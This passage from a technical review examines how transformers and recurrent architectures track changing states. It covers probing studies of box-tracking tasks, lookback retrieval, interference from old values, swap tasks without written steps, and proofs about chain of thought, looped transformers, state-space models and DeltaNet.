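| H2 | waits until the text names the queried box | only the contents of that box |
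| H3 | applies the operations on that box in order | older contents in lower layers, newer ones in higher layers |
| H4 | combines those operations in parallel | older and final contents in the same layers |

In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for every object's location were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for whether an object is in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, which favours H2. But the 90% figure overstates how well the probes read the box's contents, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. The CodeLlama probes identified only 63% of the objects in the queried box, and only 57% of the objects they identified as being in the box were actually there.

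The probes for earlier contents showed no ordering by layer, so Tang and colleagues favour H4. This result is stronger evidence against the sequential algorithm than against a scan. Partway through a scan, the last position holds a composition of recent updates rather than an earlier state of the box, so a scan wouldn't produce the pattern for H3 either.

Probes at the box numbers inside the operations give better evidence against a scan. A scan that computes every state leaves each position with the state after its own update. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the final layer to read a box's contents where an operation mentions the box. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects that were there, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The figures for Llama were 51% and 15%.

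### A tag for removed objects

If a model gathers information about a box only at the end, it needs a way to leave out objects that an earlier sentence removed. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score as the next word with and without a REMOVE sentence. The removed object fell in the ranking when the sentence was included. It also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question wasn't about.

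The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. Inside a REMOVE sentence, the probes detected "removed" at both the object's name and the box number. When they erased this signal at the object's name in an early layer, CodeLlama listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The signal the model uses therefore seems to mark the object as removed everywhere, without recording which box it came from. Each object exists only once in the original texts, so this shortcut gives the right answers.

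The shortcut should fail on three kinds of text that the original dataset lacks. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each and tried to fix the failures by erasing the tag in one layer.

| Text | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama / Llama | Failures repaired, CodeLlama / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
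| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The hat example is weak evidence, because nobody can carry out that instruction as written and a reader might guess the writer meant Box 3. The pill example has only one sensible reading, and both models often fail it. The order of the two operations matters in the peach example. Llama nearly always gets that example right, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few texts. CodeLlama usually gets it wrong, and erasing the tag seldom helps, since the model also has to work out which operation came last.

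Each of these texts tests one or two operations, so the errors can't be due to a shortage of layers.

### Why is there no scan?

Li and colleagues found scan-like mechanisms (AA and PAA) in networks they had trained on permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models behave differently because the box texts name the objects. A model can copy a word such as "watch" from the text, so it has less need to keep a record of the boxes.

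A second explanation is that the box format doesn't require more depth as the number of operations grows. A model only has to find the last sentence about each object, which gives the same answer as composing the updates and takes less work.

The box texts can't separate these explanations, because every operation both names the object and gives its destination. An experiment could separate them by using two other kinds of sentence. "The apple and the pear trade places" names everything that moves, but with five or more objects, tracking a long list of such trades is as hard as the S5 word problem. "Everything moves one box to the right", with the last box leading back to the first, names no objects, but a model only has to count the sentences.

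If named objects discourage state tracking, probes should find intermediate states for the unnamed rotations but not for the trades. If models compose updates only when a task demands it, probes should find the opposite. The English sentences that Li and colleagues used, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", don't help distinguish these explanations because they neither name an object nor give its final place.

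The experiment would also have to control for training. Li and colleagues studied networks trained on the task itself, mostly with the correct state given after every update, while Tang and colleagues used models trained on general text and code. A pretrained model might fail on both kinds of sentence and show no intermediate states for either. Training copies of one model on each kind, with the same feedback, would avoid this problem.

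### Retrieval by looking back

Work on simpler stories shows in more detail how a model can answer such questions without composing anything. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one character believes a container holds. Most of the experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on 80 examples that it answers correctly.

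They call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word, next to the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model has to answer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload.

In these stories, the reference information is order of appearance. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for the character and the container at the drink's position. The question then triggers two lookbacks. One uses the character and the container to determine whether the answer is the first or the second drink, and the other uses that ordinal to fetch the drink's name.

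A patching experiment shows when the last position's vector holds a drink's ordinal and when it holds the drink's name. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In another story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. Copying the last position's vector from the tea story into the coffee story between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The vector must have carried "first drink" and not "tea". Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, so by then the vector held the name itself.

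This method takes the same number of lookups however many sentences the story has. But each character fills a container only once, so the stories don't test how a lookback would select between an old value and a new one.

Tang and colleagues found a similar mechanism for PUT. They identified the attention heads that retrieve an object from the opening description and those that retrieve one from a PUT sentence. In the later steps, the two sets overlap considerably, and both pass the object's position through the same directions in the residual stream. In the early steps, where the model associates an object with a box, the sets share few heads, but one set can largely replace the other. CodeLlama thus looks up "Put the watch into Box 1" as a fact, much as it does "the watch is in Box 1", rather than applying it as a change to the box's contents.

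Models sometimes take a similar approach when they write out their reasoning. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on tracking people's positions in a line. When updates moved people by a given number of places, models collected each person's updates and added them up out of order, which works because the order doesn't affect the sum. Swaps can't be handled one person at a time like this, because where a person ends up depends on where the others were. The weaker models failed to keep track of the line after swaps.

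### Old values that interfere

Retrieval can also fail when the text contains several values for the same thing. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of assignments such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hammer". Each of the 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order, and the model had to give the latest value of every key. Each assignment replaces that key's previous value, so finding the latest one takes no more layers for 400 values than for 3.

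Accuracy nevertheless fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values per key, though more slowly in larger models. With few values, most errors were values from just before the right one. As the number grew, the errors came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually many answers had never appeared in the text. Psychologists call this kind of error proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

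We would also expect outdated answers from a sequential algorithm that runs out of layers, but it would keep returning the value from about the same early update, however many more followed. An unfinished scan would lose the oldest updates and keep the newest, so it would usually get a recently assigned key right. Neither pattern matches errors that start close to the right value and spread to earlier ones as the stream grows.

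The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and Sun kept the amount of text fixed and changed only how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two keys but scored below 5% when asked about all 46. The model generates each answer in a separate pass through its layers, so asking about more keys doesn't reduce the depth available for any answer. In another experiment, every key received 20 values and only the length of the values changed. Every model's score fell below 40% when the values went from one word to ten, even though the number of updates stayed the same.

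Two of their other results are less useful for distinguishing the causes. When all the updates to one key came together instead of mixed with the rest, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Running out of layers can produce such a drop, but this task still needs only the last value, so the drop alone doesn't identify the cause. The advantage of larger models is also ambiguous, because they usually have more layers as well as more parameters.

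Wang and Sun's tests of finished models can't establish their conclusion that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers, since a different kind of training might remove the problem. But the pattern is widespread. In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse, and the models typically erred by giving early values in place of later ones. This fits the finding that Qwen and Llama models can give an old value even when a probe can still read the current one from their final layer.

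### Swaps without written steps

To see whether pretrained models run out of layers, we need tasks that can't be solved by looking up the last value. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on tracking letters in four boxes. Each update swaps the contents of two boxes, and the model has to give the final arrangement without writing out any steps. A random guess is right one time in 24, or 4.2%. The table gives the accuracy of some of the instruction-tuned models.

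| Model | 2 swaps | 4 to 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 3.7% |

Qwen3-14B got 99.7% of the 24-swap lists right when it wrote down the arrangement after each swap, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the task. On two-swap lists, it must often have composed both swaps, because the arrangement after only one swap has the wrong parity and can never be the right answer.

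On lists of four or more swaps, the models didn't use parity either. All of Xin's lists contain an even number of swaps, which leaves 12 possible final arrangements. Guessing among those 12 would give 8.3% accuracy, twice what the capable models averaged.

The limits from complexity theory can't explain these failures. Rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, so some fixed number of layers is enough for a list of swaps of any length. Even the sequential algorithm would need only about four layers for four swaps, and Qwen3-14B has 40.

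But a pretrained model may use far more than one layer per swap. In Llama-3-70B, the lookbacks in a simple story occur between roughly layers 33 and 56. If every swap needed a retrieval spanning a similar number of layers, 40 layers might be enough for only two swaps. The model would then run out of layers because of how it uses them, which training could change.

The Qwen3 results give this idea mixed support. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers and scored about the same on two swaps (46.3% and 44.7%). But the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers and scored 8.7% and 23.3%, so depth is not the only factor.

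### Frontier models

The newest large models do better on some tasks of this kind. A forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, tested OpenAI's models on lists of variable updates such as "b = b - d", without reasoning tokens. It measured how many steps each model could handle while still getting half the answers right. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, handled about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

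A model can need fewer sequential steps than such a list has lines. In the post's sample problem, the model has to give the final value of d after 20 updates to four variables. Nine of the updates don't affect the answer, and the longest chain of updates that each depend on the one before has only eight.

Astra could sometimes predict the answer without doing all the steps, because multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. Two further versions of the task avoid this, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

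Other tests of Astra involve chains of lookups instead of updates to a state. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions, which required chains of up to ten lookups. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%, though with a different prompt. Ten lookups would take about ten layers at one per layer, and fewer if the model combined them in pairs, so a perfect score doesn't require unusual depth.

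In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani tested models on questions that require recalling a chain of facts. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital along the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, they scored 20% and 0%. A model can fail on these questions even when it has layers left, as it can on the questions about the spouse of a song's performer.

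None of these results gives a number of updates per layer, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4, Sol or Astra has. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra passes its data through some layers repeatedly, which would make its depth larger than its number of distinct layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the reply of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That doesn't give a depth for Astra without a figure for GPT-4.

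Astra's lead on swaps could come from a modest increase in depth, or from training that makes better use of the same depth. The forum post treats the lead as surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. That would be right if each update took a fixed number of layers, but in the small transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on A5, about five more layers doubled the number of updates they could compose. At that rate, eight more layers would triple it.

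## What gets round the limit?

In a single forward pass, a transformer's lower layers can't use a state computed in a higher layer. A model can get round this by writing the state down as text, running the same layers again, or using layers that carry a state from each position to the next. All three methods make the chain of computation grow with the input, but they differ in the resources they need.

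### Writing the state down

When a language model generates text, it chooses a token at the top of the network and then takes that token as input at the bottom. A model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer can therefore bring a state back to the lowest layer. For the four swaps that lead to D C E B A, it could write C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A, and then the answer. Each step applies one swap to the last written row, so the number of layers needed doesn't depend on the number of swaps.

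Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, by writing t tokens. A Turing machine can read n updates and keep track of one of finitely many states in about n steps, so about n written tokens are enough for any finite-state world, including the 120 orderings of five objects. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

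To apply the seventh update, the model first has to find it. This is awkward because attention computes averages, so a count of q items at position i comes out as q/i, and two positions with the same count hold different fractions. The proof removes the denominator with a "layer-norm hash",

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) divided by its length.

A count of 3 gives φ(0.6, 0.2) at position 5 and φ(0.3, 0.1) at position 10. Both equal (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22), so attention can match them. Two equal counts score 1, while counts of 3 and 4 score 0.997, so the match has to be very precise. The proof therefore uses average-hard attention. It also assumes that each layer can normalise a chosen part of the residual stream, and that a position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.

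*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result through circuits. A transformer with constant depth, constant precision and a width proportional to log n can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if it writes T tokens. It can write the output of one gate at a time, so the circuit's depth no longer matters. A circuit needs a number of gates proportional to n to apply n updates from a finite set in order, so a linear number of tokens is again enough. Without written steps, a transformer under the same assumptions could solve only problems in AC0.

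Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer that writes only O(log n) tokens stays within TC0, even though log n rounds of a scan can compose n updates. It stays there because a circuit can try every possible chain of thought at once. Suppose the model writes ten tokens for 1,024 updates, and each token is one of the 120 rows. Then there are 120^10 possible chains, or about 6 × 10^20, which is roughly n^6.9 and so still polynomial in n. For every chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether the transformer would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

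A round of layers does more than a written token because it produces a new vector at every position. A token adds one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, so log n tokens carry only O(log n) bits in total.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), if there is no limit on how many tokens a model can write, even hard attention is enough to recognise every language that a Turing machine can recognise.

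### Learning to write the steps

Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on permutation composition, repeated squaring, circuit evaluation and modular addition. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, they learned the tasks once their depth passed a small threshold. Without written steps, the first three tasks needed a very deep model or couldn't be learned at all. Xin's tests of Qwen3-14B on lists of swaps showed that written steps also help pretrained models.

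Models can also learn to write steps when training rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that list the links of two chains in any order and then name a starting item. The model has to give the last item in the chain that contains the starting item. Tracking one object through a list of rearrangements can take this form, with links from each position before an update to the position where the update moves the object there. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such problem in one step.

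They proved that reinforcement learning can teach a one-layer transformer with linear attention to write out the chain item by item. The reward doesn't favour this method, because a model that wandered back and forth before reaching the end would score just as well. Training has to include enough easy examples, in which the starting item is near the end of its chain. The model can then follow longer chains than it saw in training. As the share of easy examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible for long chains. The proof simplifies the setting, for example by letting the model write only items from the chains. But they also report experiments with Qwen models on mathematics that support the role of easy examples.

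Written reasoning is slow because every token takes a full pass through the network, and the passes have to happen in order. A model that writes the state after each of 1,000 updates needs about 1,000 passes. It needs more when the state is large, because rewriting all of it after each update takes many tokens. The Turing machine simulations avoid this by writing only what changed and looking back for the latest value of everything else. But Wang and Sun found that this kind of lookup fails when a text contains many old values.

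Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning "a cop out" for ordinary inferences. People settle on the meaning of a word like "bank" without talking themselves through it, and a model that has to spell out each step uses up time and context. This objection is about efficiency and doesn't affect the theorems about what a model can compute with written steps.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer applies a block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. With s layers before the block, r layers inside it and t layers after it, K loops give a total depth of s + rK + t. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finite-state worlds has r = 8 and t = 9 and needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops.

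They also show that looping can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. This problem is NL-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. Their network has 17 initial layers, a looped block of two layers and one final layer. After l loops, it has determined for every pair of points whether a path of at most 2^l links joins them. The next loop tries every point as a midpoint and so finds paths up to twice as long.

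With 32 layers, this network can handle 128 points, but it needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end. That is n³ tokens for n points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is about 2.1 billion points, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded. A graph of that size would need around 10^28 blank tokens, so the number of tokens becomes a problem long before the depth does.

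Mozer and colleagues write that looping in depth "does not enable indefinite state tracking", arguing that it only adds more layers for the state to move up through. This is consistent with the theorem that a looped transformer can track any finite-state world over lists of any length, because the theorem lets the number of loops grow with the length of the list. With a fixed number of loops, the theorem's construction works only up to some maximum length.

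| Loops | Total layers | Updates composed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 | 32 |
| 10 | 89 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 169 | 1,048,576 |

The model would need one more loop each time the text doubled in length. This growth is slow, but a long enough text would still need more loops than a model with a preset maximum could run.

The slow growth also depends on using a scan. If the composed maps are too large to store, a looped transformer may have to apply one update per loop. For 1,000 updates, it would apply its block 1,000 times at each of 1,000 positions, or a million times in all, while a recurrent network would apply its layer only 1,000 times.

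### A trained looped model

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the next token. The block starts from random noise and receives the encoded text again in every loop. During training, they varied the number of loops at random and backpropagated through only the last eight.

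The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of science questions. SciQ mostly tests recall, and ARC-Challenge is harder.

| Loops | Total layers | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9% | 37.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 38.2% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one loop. With 32 loops, it solved 35% or 42%, depending on how strictly the answers were scored. It wrote out its reasoning in both cases, so looping and written steps can work together.

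Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of parameters but no looping. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 9% to 10%. However, the looped model used much more computation per token, and training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore shows that extra passes through the same weights are useful, but not that they are better than an equally deep stack of separate layers.

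These benchmarks don't measure how many updates the model can compose. Accuracy on the science questions barely changes between 16 and 32 loops, so the questions may not need 132 layers of sequential computation. He and Wu ran the closest test of state tracking, in which more loops raised the score on S5, though their transformers were probably undertrained.

### Recurrence across layers and positions

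Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent designs by where they send information back and by how many tokens they process in each recurrent step. The table gives one or two examples of each combination.

| Recurrence | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across layers | looped transformers | Recirculation | none listed |
| Across positions | block-recurrent transformers | Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
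| Across both | recurrent memory transformers | feedback transformers | Coconut |

Looped transformers are in the first column because each loop processes the whole input at once. In feedback transformers, the recurrent models that Fan and colleagues tested on made-up programs, low layers can read what high layers computed at earlier positions. Coconut feeds the vector from the last layer back in as the next input, in place of a token, so it works like written reasoning without losing information by choosing a single token.

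According to Mozer and colleagues, tracking arbitrary updates indefinitely requires a model that can't process a training text in parallel. They define a recurrent step as one that prevents this, but their table includes Mamba and DeltaNet, which can both be trained in parallel. The requirement is also too strict for worlds with a fixed number of states, because some recurrent layers can track any such world and still be trained in parallel with a scan.

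### Why the matrices matter

Merrill and colleagues also proved how much the state-space models they trained can compute. These models all follow the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i-1) + B_i x_i.

If the vector h starts at zero, it becomes, after three tokens,

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the sums, so what matters is whether they can also compute the products of the A matrices.

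| Matrices | What the circuit must compute | In TC0? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every token | a power of one matrix | yes | S4 model |
| Diagonal, chosen by the token | separate products of ordinary numbers | yes | Mamba |
| Unrestricted, chosen by the token | an ordered product of matrices | not if TC0 and NC1 differ | IDS4 |

The result for diagonal matrices extends to any set of matrices that can all be made diagonal by the same change of coordinates. Such matrices commute, so their product doesn't depend on the order of the updates. A model that stacks a fixed number of these layers is still in TC0. An earlier proof that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network assumed unlimited depth, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

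With unrestricted matrices, one layer can track any finite-state world. The vector h has a 1 in the entry for the current state and a 0 in the entry for every other state. Each update's matrix moves the 1 to the entry for the next state. Multiplying these matrices composes the updates, and because matrix multiplication is associative, a scan can compute all the states in parallel.

One such layer can do what a fixed stack of transformer layers can't because the scan inside it takes about log n rounds, so its true depth grows with the length of the input. When the model generates text, the layer instead updates its state once per token.

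The drawback is the size of the matrices. With 100 entries in h, an unrestricted matrix has 10,000 entries, and multiplying two of them in the usual way takes a million multiplications. Multiplying two diagonal matrices of the same size takes only 100. Merrill and colleagues point out that long products of matrices can also make the training signal vanish or explode. Mamba's products of ordinary numbers carry a similar risk. Merrill and colleagues also consider applying a nonlinear function after each update. This turns the layer into an ordinary recurrent network, which can track the same worlds, but a scan can no longer compute it directly.

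### One swap as a reflection

DeltaNet uses matrices that are cheaper than unrestricted ones but can still mix the entries of the state. Its state is a matrix S, which it updates by the rule

S_i = S_(i-1) (I − β_i k_i k_i^T) + β_i v_i k_i^T.

Here k_i is a vector of length 1 used as an address, v_i is the value to store there, and I is the identity matrix. The number β_i controls how much of the old content at that address the update removes. The matrix I − β_i k_i k_i^T multiplies the part of the memory along k_i by 1 − β_i and leaves the rest unchanged, so one vector and one number describe the matrix completely. A version called Gated DeltaNet can also make the whole memory fade.

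To see how this can perform a swap, let one row of S be 1 2 3 4 5, standing for the objects A B C D E. We want to exchange positions 1 and 3 without storing anything new, so we set v to zero and choose

k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) / √2.

The row's component along k is (1 − 3)/√2 = −√2. Subtracting β times this component, in the direction of k, adds β to the first entry and takes β from the third.

| β | Row afterwards |
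|---|---|
| 0 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 2 2.5 4 5 |
| 1 | 2 2 2 4 5 |
| 2 | 3 2 1 4 5 |

With β = 2, the row stands for C B A D E, the result of the swap. The update is then a Householder reflection, which reverses the component along k. With β = 1, both positions hold the average of the two values, so no later update can recover which object was where.

The usual DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so 1 − β is never negative. This factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix I − βkk^T, the amount by which the matrix stretches a particular direction. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of allowing negative eigenvalues in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Steifer (2026) summarises their results in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. At finite precision, linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues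 can't compute parity. With negative eigenvalues, a single number is enough, since each flip can multiply it by −1. Products of matrices of the form I − βkk^T can represent any finite-state world.

Extending the range of β adds no parameters and still allows DeltaNet to be trained in parallel, so Mozer and colleagues consider it one of the most promising directions. Training can also find the right setting, as it did in the experiment with Python swaps.

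One reflection per token is enough when every update is a swap, but a five-cycle takes four swaps. DeltaProduct, which Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore applies several of these updates per token. Four are enough for any rearrangement of five objects. For A5, two can be enough, because its 60 elements correspond to the rotations of a regular dodecahedron and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. The extra updates make the recurrence longer, so with four per token, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 4,000 recurrent steps.

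### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

A recurrent layer has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't store every detail of a long text that might be needed later. Attention can look up those details in the earlier text. Some recent language models combine the two. As Steifer describes, Qwen3-Next has 48 layers that alternate runs of recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers with attention, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid replaces most of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet.

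Steifer proves an advantage for such hybrids on a small task. The model reads n bits and then a position j, and it must answer yes if either bit j is 1 or the string has an odd number of 1s, but not both. For the string 1011 and j = 2, the answer is yes because bit 2 is 0 and the string has three 1s.

At constant precision, a hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing intermediate steps. The DeltaNet layer tracks parity and the attention layers find bit j. A model with only attention has to write a number of tokens that grows as a power of the input length. A model with only DeltaNet layers needs at least n − 1 bits of memory, because it has to store enough to answer for every possible j. Writing more tokens afterwards doesn't help, since the model can't recover bits it didn't store.

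This result is proved without relying on a conjecture, but only for constant precision. With O(log n) bits per number, attention can compute parity without writing any intermediate steps. The theory behind Olmo Hybrid allows that much precision, and its proof that attention alone is weaker relies on a conjecture about circuits.

Hybrids can't necessarily perform swaps, because the DeltaNet layers in Steifer's model of Qwen3-Next keep β between 0 and 1. Steifer writes every bit twice so that these layers can track parity, and notes that negative eigenvalues would make this unnecessary. The doubling probably works only because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, updates with β at most 1 shrink the difference between the "even" and "odd" memories whenever they reverse it, so the difference would fade over a long text.

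### Adding nonlinear recurrence to an existing model

Another option is to add a nonlinear recurrence to a transformer that has already been trained, as *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) does with a 62-layer model of 27 billion parameters. After attention, each layer mixes in about 2% to 4% of the vector it produced at the previous position. The result then goes through the MLP, so the recurrence is nonlinear and a scan can't compute it exactly.

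Exact training would have to go through the text one position at a time. Aviss instead runs the model twice in parallel. The first pass leaves out the recurrence, and the second mixes in the vectors from the first. This is a close approximation when their share of the mix is small, but the recurrent connection then carries information across only one position in each training example. When the model generates text, information can pass through that connection at every position, so the model has to carry a state through many updates without having been trained to do so.

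After training on 6,579 mathematics examples, the model scored 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A comparison model with matching fine-tuning scored 46.0%. The 61.1% score assumes that an oracle chooses the best number of passes per token, from one to four, for each question. This effectively gives the model up to four attempts at each question, so 61.1% is an upper limit on its score without the oracle. Science questions also don't test long lists of updates. Zhang and colleagues' small recurrent transformer is more direct evidence that nonlinear recurrence can help with state tracking.
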